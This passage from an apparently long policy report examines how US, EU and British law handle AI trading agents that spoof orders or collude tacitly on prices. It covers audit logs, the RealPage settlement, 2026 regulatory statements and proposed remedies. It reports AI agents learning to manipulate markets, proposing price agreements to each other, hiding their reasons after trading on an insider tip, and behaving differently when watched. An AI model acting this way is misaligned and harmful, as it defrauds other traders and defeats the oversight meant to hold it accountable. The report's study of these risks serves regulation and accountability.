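A probe for collusion would need training examples that differ in enforcement and little else. Tran and Yu's trained agents could provide some, since two of them charge the same price but only one matches a price cut. The probe would then have to work on models and markets it wasn't trained on, because otherwise it might have learned only to tell those two agents apart.

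### Records that let someone reconstruct a trade

Tran and Yu could rebuild GPT-5.2's sessions because they had saved the prices and the agents' files and knew which version of the model had run. An investigator examining a suspicious trade afterward can do the same only if the firm kept such records.

Ren and colleagues propose testing whether a reviewer could reconstruct a single decision from the records alone. They look for five things. The table applies these to their invented case of the doctored NVIDIA headline and the order that followed it on Day 5.

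| Record | For the Day 5 order |
|---|---|
| Time-stamped inputs | The headline, the feed that carried it and when it arrived |
| Reasoning | "Upgrade signals upside", with 90% confidence |
| Model version and settings | The model, prompt and sampling settings in use that day |
| Link from order to intent | A request to buy 1,000 shares, within a limit of 3,000 |
| Human intervention | The desk head's approval |

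Only the reasoning depends on the agent's word. The other records let a reviewer check it, provided that the agent can't edit them.

No study in Ren and colleagues' survey kept all five kinds of record: inputs, reasoning, the link to each order, human approvals and the policy version. None kept more than three. Alpha Arena, for example, kept the first three, and the system that separates proposing a trade from authorizing it kept the last three. Reasoning and inputs were the most common records, and human approvals were among the rarest. Ren and colleagues call their classification provisional because they could read some studies only as abstracts or summaries. Their survey also covers only published research, and a bank may log much more than a research team does.

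Even the five records would omit the note in the agent's memory that links the headline to the order. Ren and colleagues list memory as one of five further signals. The others are messages between agents, results over time, outside records such as broker statements, and whether the agent repeats its decision when given the same inputs. In their example, the broker filled only 800 of the 1,000 shares ordered on Day 5, so the broker's books show 2,800 shares while the agent's show 3,000.

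Existing record-keeping rules may not cover most of an agent's prompts, memory and reasoning. American broker-dealers must store electronic records so that nobody can alter them unnoticed, but those rules cover the firm's books. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems, but its list of high-risk uses doesn't include algorithmic trading.

Good records would also make forced deviation tests more practical. With the right model version, prompt, memory and price history, an investigator could restart an agent just before a suspicious round and show it a rival's price cut that never happened. This would test one firm's agent without recreating the whole market. The investigator would need such records from both firms to find out whether each was deterring the other from cutting prices. No study that Ren and colleagues reviewed has recorded coordination between firms in a live market.

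## How the law treats manipulation without intent and collusion without agreement

In the United States, the spoofing rule requires intent, and the main rule against cartels requires an agreement. An exchange's records may show a trading agent placing large orders and cancelling them day after day, or a forced price cut may show that two sellers' agents punish undercutting, but neither finding proves that anybody broke the law.

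### Spoofing that nobody intended

The Commodity Exchange Act, which governs American futures markets, defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Prosecutors could show that Michael Coscia's trading met that definition because a programmer testified about the software's instructions. Byrd's simulated trader learned to spoof from its profits alone. If a real firm owned it, the firm's defence lawyer would argue that spoofing requires intent, that a program has no mind for a court to examine, and that the firm neither wanted nor foresaw what the program did.

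The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) said in 2013 guidance that it does not treat reckless trading as spoofing. However, its general anti-fraud rule covers manipulative schemes that a trader carries out recklessly, and appeals courts mostly read the main securities fraud rule the same way. Parts of the Securities Act require only negligence, but they apply to misleading people in the offer or sale of securities, so they may not cover a false order in a futures market. A regulator that caught an agent spoofing would therefore probably do better to allege fraud rather than spoofing.

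Courts have little experience finding intent in software. In a Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2*, a fault on a cryptocurrency platform led a trading program to sell ether at about 250 times the market rate. The platform reversed the trades, and the dispute depended partly on whether the program's owner had known of a mistake. The courts looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program, because the program did only what its code specified. The trial judge left open how the law should treat a computer that could be said to have a mind of its own.

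That case was a contract dispute and doesn't bind American courts. The approach suits a rule-based bot but doesn't work well for a learning agent, whose programmer may have known only that the strategy would be profitable. An LLM agent leaves more evidence. If its notes contain "enter large buy orders, sell, cancel", a court could use them to establish the orders' purpose without deciding whether a model has a mind. Agents that hide their reasons, as GPT-4 did after trading on an insider tip, would leave a less helpful record.

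The claim that the owner could not have foreseen the conduct will often be the weakest part of the defence. Recklessness here means, roughly, ignoring a danger so obvious that the trader must have been aware of it. Researchers have published examples of agents learning to manipulate since at least 2020, although a judge might not expect a trading firm to follow that literature. The firm's own alerts are stronger evidence. If its surveillance software flags 40 sell-then-cancel episodes in March and the firm leaves the agent running, it can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen more in April.

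These cases are slow even with human defendants. In April 2015 the CFTC accused Kraft and Mondelez of manipulating wheat prices in 2011. The case ended in May 2022 with a $16 million penalty and no admissions, according to Latham & Watkins in *How Selig May Approach CFTC Agricultural Enforcement*.

Regulators can avoid the question of intent by charging a firm with poor supervision. In 2013 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined the broker Knight Capital $12 million after faulty software made more than four million unwanted trades in about 45 minutes. Nobody intended the trades, but the SEC only had to show that Knight lacked proper controls. The CFTC has a similar rule that requires the firms it registers to supervise their business diligently. But a person who runs a trading agent from home has no comparable duty, and a registered firm with good controls could still have an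 agent that finds a scheme the controls miss.

Employers are generally liable for what employees do in their jobs, and a court can treat a trader's intent as the firm's, but a software agent may have no intent to attribute. American consumer law avoids this problem because a business can deceive its customers without meaning to. In *A view from DC*, a column from October 2026, Zweifel-Keegan writes that liability under consumer-protection law extends to what a company's autonomous agents do, but that criminal hacking laws may not reach as far.

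### Rules based on the effect of an order

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, which Britain kept in its own law after leaving the EU, defines manipulation more broadly. The definition covers an order that "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price, and one that is likely to hold a price at an artificial level. The regulation specifically mentions cancelled orders and algorithmic strategies. The English Court of Appeal had already held under earlier rules, in a 2010 case against Winterflood Securities, that the regulator did not have to prove an intention to mislead.

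Under this definition, Byrd's agent could be found to have manipulated the market as soon as its false buy orders misled other traders. To defend the orders, its owner would have to show both that they had a legitimate reason and that they followed a practice that a regulator had formally accepted, and few such practices exist.

State of mind still matters in some cases. Spreading false information is manipulation only if the person knew, or ought to have known, that it was misleading. The EU's criminal rules apply to serious, intentional abuse. An EU regulation with examples of manipulation describes spoofing as entering orders with no intention of executing them. A regulator also has to distinguish a spoofer from a market maker whose cancelled quotes happened to mislead someone, most naturally by looking at the purpose of the orders. So the European rules make it easier to act against unintended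 manipulation, but a regulator must still explain what made an order misleading.

European firms must also try to prevent manipulation. MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, has detailed rules for algorithmic trading known as RTS 6. They require an investment firm to test an algorithm before using it, monitor it in real time, run automated surveillance for manipulation, and be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. A firm that skips the tests breaks these rules even if its agent never manipulates the market.

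RTS 6 also requires new tests after a substantial update. For a rule-based bot, that usually means somebody changed the code. A learning agent that updates its estimates after every trade changes constantly, and each change may look too small to count as substantial. An LLM agent that adds notes to its memory raises the same problem. A firm could freeze the agent between tests, which would simplify compliance but stop the agent from adapting to the market.

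According to Ren and colleagues, a European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) briefing on algorithmic trading holds firms fully responsible for algorithms that come from third parties, and extends ESMA's expectations on governance and explainability to AI. Many British firms rely mainly on their suppliers' assurances, and firms that do the same under ESMA's rules would be responsible for systems they don't understand well.

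### High prices that nobody agreed on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American cartel law of 1890, prohibits every "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Two sellers that each keep prices high because they fear the other's response have not made a contract or joined a conspiracy. In 1954 the Supreme Court confirmed that parallel behaviour alone does not establish a conspiracy, and since 2007 a plaintiff has had to allege facts that suggest an agreement before a case can proceed. Courts look for additional evidence, such as secret meetings or price rises that would make no sense for a firm acting alone.

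Legal scholars argued about this gap long before sellers used software. In 1962, Donald Turner argued that courts could offer no sensible remedy, because a seller with few rivals can't help considering how they will react, and a judge can hardly order it to ignore them. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that tacit collusion is close to an ordinary agreement, since one seller's price increase works like an offer that the others accept by raising their own prices.

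Pricing agents weaken Turner's objection, because a judge can't inspect how a manager thinks about rivals but can order a firm to change its agent and have the result tested. Tran and Yu changed one sentence of GPT-5.2's objective, and it stopped punishing price cuts. The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed prohibiting pricing algorithms that reward rivals for high prices and punish them for low ones, using tests of the algorithm as the evidence. The law would then have to define how strongly an algorithm may respond to a price cut. If it prohibited responses stronger than the firm's short-run profit justifies, the court would need to know the firm's costs and its customers' demand, and both sides would hire economists to dispute them.

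The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against "unfair methods of competition", a broader phrase than the Sherman Act's. It tried to use this power against four makers of a petrol additive, each of which had adopted practices that made it easier to avoid competing, such as announcing price rises in advance. An appeals court overturned the FTC's order in 1984 because the firms had acted independently and the agency had not shown that their conduct was otherwise oppressive. That decision discourages the FTC from using the power against tacit collusion.

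EU and British law both prohibit "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In 1972 the EU's Court of Justice described a concerted practice as coordination that falls short of an agreement but "knowingly substitutes practical co-operation" for the risks of competition. A single exchange of pricing plans can be enough. However, the court has also held that firms may adapt intelligently to their rivals' observed or expected behavior. In its 1993 *Wood Pulp* judgment, it ruled that parallel prices do not prove a concerted practice unless coordination is the only plausible explanation. Pricing by two Q-learning programs that respond to public prices would probably be lawful, even if a forced deviation test showed that the programs punish price cuts.

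Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has one power that does not depend on an agreement or a concerted practice. It can investigate a whole market and order changes if it finds that some feature of the market harms competition. It could require sellers to change their pricing software without accusing any of them of an offence. These investigations often take well over a year, though, and they do not lead to fines for past conduct.

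### Messages and shared suppliers

The gap in cartel law narrows a lot when agents can communicate. Some of the agents selling in lechmazur's auctions proposed minimum prices to each other in a chat. If the others accepted and their owners were real firms, a court could probably find an agreement even if no person had read the messages. Most American states have adopted a contract law that lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing. That law covers ordinary contracts, but it would be odd if agents could commit their owners to a purchase and not to a price-fixing agreement. A criminal cartel conviction would still require human intent.

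Rivals can also collude through a shared supplier. In the EU's *Eturas* case, Lithuanian travel agencies used the same booking system, whose administrator sent them a message about a 3% cap on online discounts. The Court of Justice held in 2016 that a court could presume that agencies aware of the message had taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it. The presumption could apply even if an agency never replied to the message or spoke to its rivals.

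American lawyers call an arrangement between one supplier and several competing customers a hub and spokes, with the supplier as the hub. Plaintiffs usually also have to prove a rim, meaning an understanding among the competitors themselves, so separate contracts with one supplier may not be enough. In 2025 an appeals court ruled against guests of Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The guests had not claimed that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data.

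The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that it collected nonpublic information from landlords and ran it through software that aligned their rents (Mealey's, *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute*, 2026). The two sides settled in November 2025. The Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) records that RealPage consented without a trial, a finding on any issue, or an admission, and Rico (2025) reported that it would pay no damages. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). By July the same court had also entered a final judgment by consent against the landlord LivCor.

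Under its settlement with the US Department of Justice, RealPage must stop using competitors' nonpublic, competitively sensitive information to recommend rents and stop training its models on data from active leases, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). ProPublica reported that the company also agreed to end the market surveys it used to gather such information. The restrictions last seven years, or four if the Department decides it no longer needs to oversee the company, according to Reed Smith's *Algorithmic pricing under pressure*. The law firm Morris, Manning & Martin concluded in *Rent Price Fixing?* (2025) that landlords could carry on "mostly with business as usual".

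That may be too dismissive, since pooled confidential data made RealPage's advice different from a landlord's own market research. But the settlement doesn't restrict software that uses only public prices. In a related July filing, the Department of Justice (2026) specifies that information doesn't become nonpublic merely because a third party sells it by subscription. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed only their rivals' posted prices, and German petrol stations have to publish their prices. Because the case never reached trial, no court decided whether competitors' use of RealPage's software amounted to an agreement.

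California went further with AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. The law bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or while coercing someone else to adopt the prices it recommends. It also makes it easier to sue under the state's cartel law, because plaintiffs no longer need to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

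The definition of a common pricing algorithm may be broad enough to cover two shops that give their rivals' prices to the same language model. The shops would break the law only if they conspired or one party coerced another. Two shops with separately trained agents probably don't share an algorithm. The lower pleading standard may matter more than the new prohibitions because it lets more plaintiffs reach discovery, where they can demand a defendant's code, prompts and logs. Plaintiffs in federal courts may still have to meet the stricter federal standard.

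The table applies these rules to conduct from the experiments, assuming that real firms owned the agents. No court has ruled on any of these situations, so the table gives only likely answers.

| What the agents did | United States | EU and Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Learned to place and cancel false orders (Byrd) | Not spoofing without human intent; fraud if the owner was reckless | Manipulation, if the orders misled or were likely to |
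| Bought to attract trend-followers, then sold (Dou, Goldstein and Ji) | Hard to prove, because the purchases were genuine | Possibly manipulation, if the price became artificial |
| Moved a rival with misleading posts (Byrd) | Fraud if the owner was reckless | Manipulation if the owner ought to have known |
| Traded less because of a price trigger (Dou, Goldstein and Ji) | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
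| Proposed and accepted prices in a chat (lechmazur) | Probably an agreement | An agreement or a concerted practice |
| Punished price cuts without messages (Calvano and colleagues) | Lawful | Probably lawful |

The case in the fourth row gets the least attention. The harm comes from orders that traders hold back, but market abuse rules mainly concern orders they send. Cartel law could apply to traders as well as shops, but it requires an agreement, and here there is none.

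### What authorities said and did in 2026

In April, American bank supervisors replaced model risk guidance that was more than a decade old. Ren and colleagues report that the new texts, SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13, exclude generative and agentic AI from their scope, describing it as novel and rapidly evolving. A bank remains responsible for what its agent does, but the new guidance doesn't cover how to validate the agent. There is a case for not writing detailed guidance about a technology that changes every few months, but banks now have clearer instructions for a conventional credit model than for an agent that can place orders.

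In January, CFTC chairman Michael Selig and SEC chairman Paul Atkins promised the "minimum effective dose" of regulation, as Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *CFTC Chairman Michael Selig Unveils the Agency's Comprehensive Regulatory Agenda* (2026) recounts. In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked Atkins about brokers that offer customers trading agents. They wrote that the practice raised serious questions about market integrity and "the accountability of AI developers", according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*.

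In September the CFTC (2026) announced a public forum on AI and agentic finance for 28 October, with one of its two sessions on whether and how the agency's rules apply when autonomous agents transact for market participants. EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026) reports that the agenda proposed no new rule. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that Selig, the CFTC chair, has promised a "grounded" approach that is mindful of the risks and has asked the industry for its views. New rules on AI in trading and financial advice are possible, according to *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*.

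In January, members of the British Parliament's Treasury Committee criticized the Bank of England and the FCA for a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to potential serious harm. The two regulators agreed in April to take steps in response, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a European Central Bank forum in Sintra in June that existing rules were "not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Relying on a human in the loop for every action was unlikely to be realistic, she said in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). Members of an expert group that advises the Bank had made a similar point in February, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (Bank of England, 2026).

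If nobody approves each order, responsibility has to rest with whoever decided to deploy the agent and keep it running. Breeden suggested that more sophisticated accountability frameworks might be needed but didn't describe one. According to now財經's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026), Breeden also compared AI models to teenagers who lie about what they have done and behave differently when watched, and insisted that a human must be responsible for a model.

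Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in a 2024 speech that trading agents might collude in ways that evade detection, and that heads of trading would be responsible if anything went wrong, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. In November 2026 Hall again said that autonomous trading agents could behave collusively, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. The same month, the committee considered what might happen if many firms' agents respond to similar information, Business Quarter reported. That danger can arise without collusion, and market abuse rules and cartel law would barely cover it.

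Making a head of trading responsible for an agent gives that person a strong reason to ask how it makes its money. This works less well against tacit collusion, because a manager who discovers that the firm's agent earns good profits by not undercutting a rival has found nothing illegal and has little reason to stop it.

### Comparing the main proposals

Four proposals come up most often. They deal with different parts of the problem, so they are not really alternatives.

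| Proposal | What it would catch | Main cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for the firm that deploys the agent | Unintended manipulation, once somebody traces it to the firm | Compensation, insurance, and less trading by cautious firms | Without intent, the law needs another way to identify manipulation |
| Testing before deployment | Known schemes, and punishment of price cuts in a replica market | Building realistic markets and repeating the tests after updates | The agent may act differently in real use |
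| Compulsory logs | Nothing directly, but investigators could reconstruct decisions | Storage, security and staff to review them | The agent's stated reasons may be false |
| Market-wide trading halts | Crashes and runaway trading | Honest traders can't trade either | Manipulation and collusion can happen without a crash |

Under strict liability, a firm pays for harm even if it was neither malicious nor careless. If a scheme earns $1 million and regulators catch one in ten such schemes, a fine has to exceed $10 million to make the scheme unprofitable on average. If regulators must also prove intent, and can do so in only one in five of the cases they catch, the fine has to exceed $50 million. Strict liability would remove the need to prove intent. It would also give the firm a reason to look for manipulation before anyone else does, and the firm is better placed to look than its victims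 are.

Strict liability would make wrongful penalties more expensive. A market maker with a 1% chance each year of wrongly receiving a $10 million fine would lose $100,000 a year on average, and would probably recover it by widening its spread. A strict rule therefore needs a good definition of the forbidden conduct. One possible test is whether an order would be worth placing if nobody reacted to it, though a court would need a reliable estimate of what the order would then have earned. Strict liability does nothing about tacit collusion unless legislators also make the collusion itself unlawful.

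Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to hold liable the firm that deploys an agent or the developer of its model. The deploying firm sets the goal, the budget and the permitted actions. The developer knows more about how the model behaves and could fix a fault for every customer at once. It would be simpler for victims if the deploying firm were liable first and could then recover some of the loss from the developer, but small firms may lack the bargaining power to get a contract that allows this.

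Testing before deployment would extend what RTS 6 already requires. The forced deviation test and the regret audit are obvious candidates for pricing agents, but neither has been part of routine supervision. The results of both also depend on which opponent the agent faces. An agent that passes against a competitive opponent may still collude with a copy of itself. A regulator would therefore have to specify a set of opponents, and developers would then tune their agents to pass against that set.

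John Lothian News reported that advisers at a CFTC meeting discussed formal verification, a more ambitious check that uses mathematical proof to establish that code is correct. It could show that an agent's software never exceeds a position limit or always blocks unauthorized orders. Proving that a learned strategy never manipulates would require an exact definition of manipulation, and the proof would have to cover how other traders react.

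Compulsory logs would make the other measures easier to enforce. Firms have mixed incentives to keep logs, because a detailed record can clear an honest firm but is also the best evidence against a guilty one. A firm that expects trouble may prefer not to know how its agent made decisions, which is a good reason to make logs compulsory and prevent firms from editing them. Ren and colleagues suggest that reviewers should always have independent evidence to check against an agent's own account of each stage of its work. Storing the logs centrally at the regulator is unattractive, because anyone who stole logs of prompts and memory would learn firms' trading strategies.

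Breeden asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch that limits or stops all trading when faulty AI models cause a meltdown. American stock markets already halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. A fall in price triggers these rules whatever caused it, so they would work against AI agents without anyone having to identify them.

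Halts can also make a fall worse. In January 2016, China introduced a similar system with lower thresholds of 5% and 7%. It closed the market early twice in four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading, and the authorities then suspended the system. Many observers thought that investors had rushed to sell before the halt could trap them. Agents that can plan ahead might learn to do the same more quickly. A halt that applied only to AI agents would spare other traders, but exchanges would need a reliable way to tell which orders came from agents. And if agents that act as market makers suddenly withdrew, there could be nobody left to buy.
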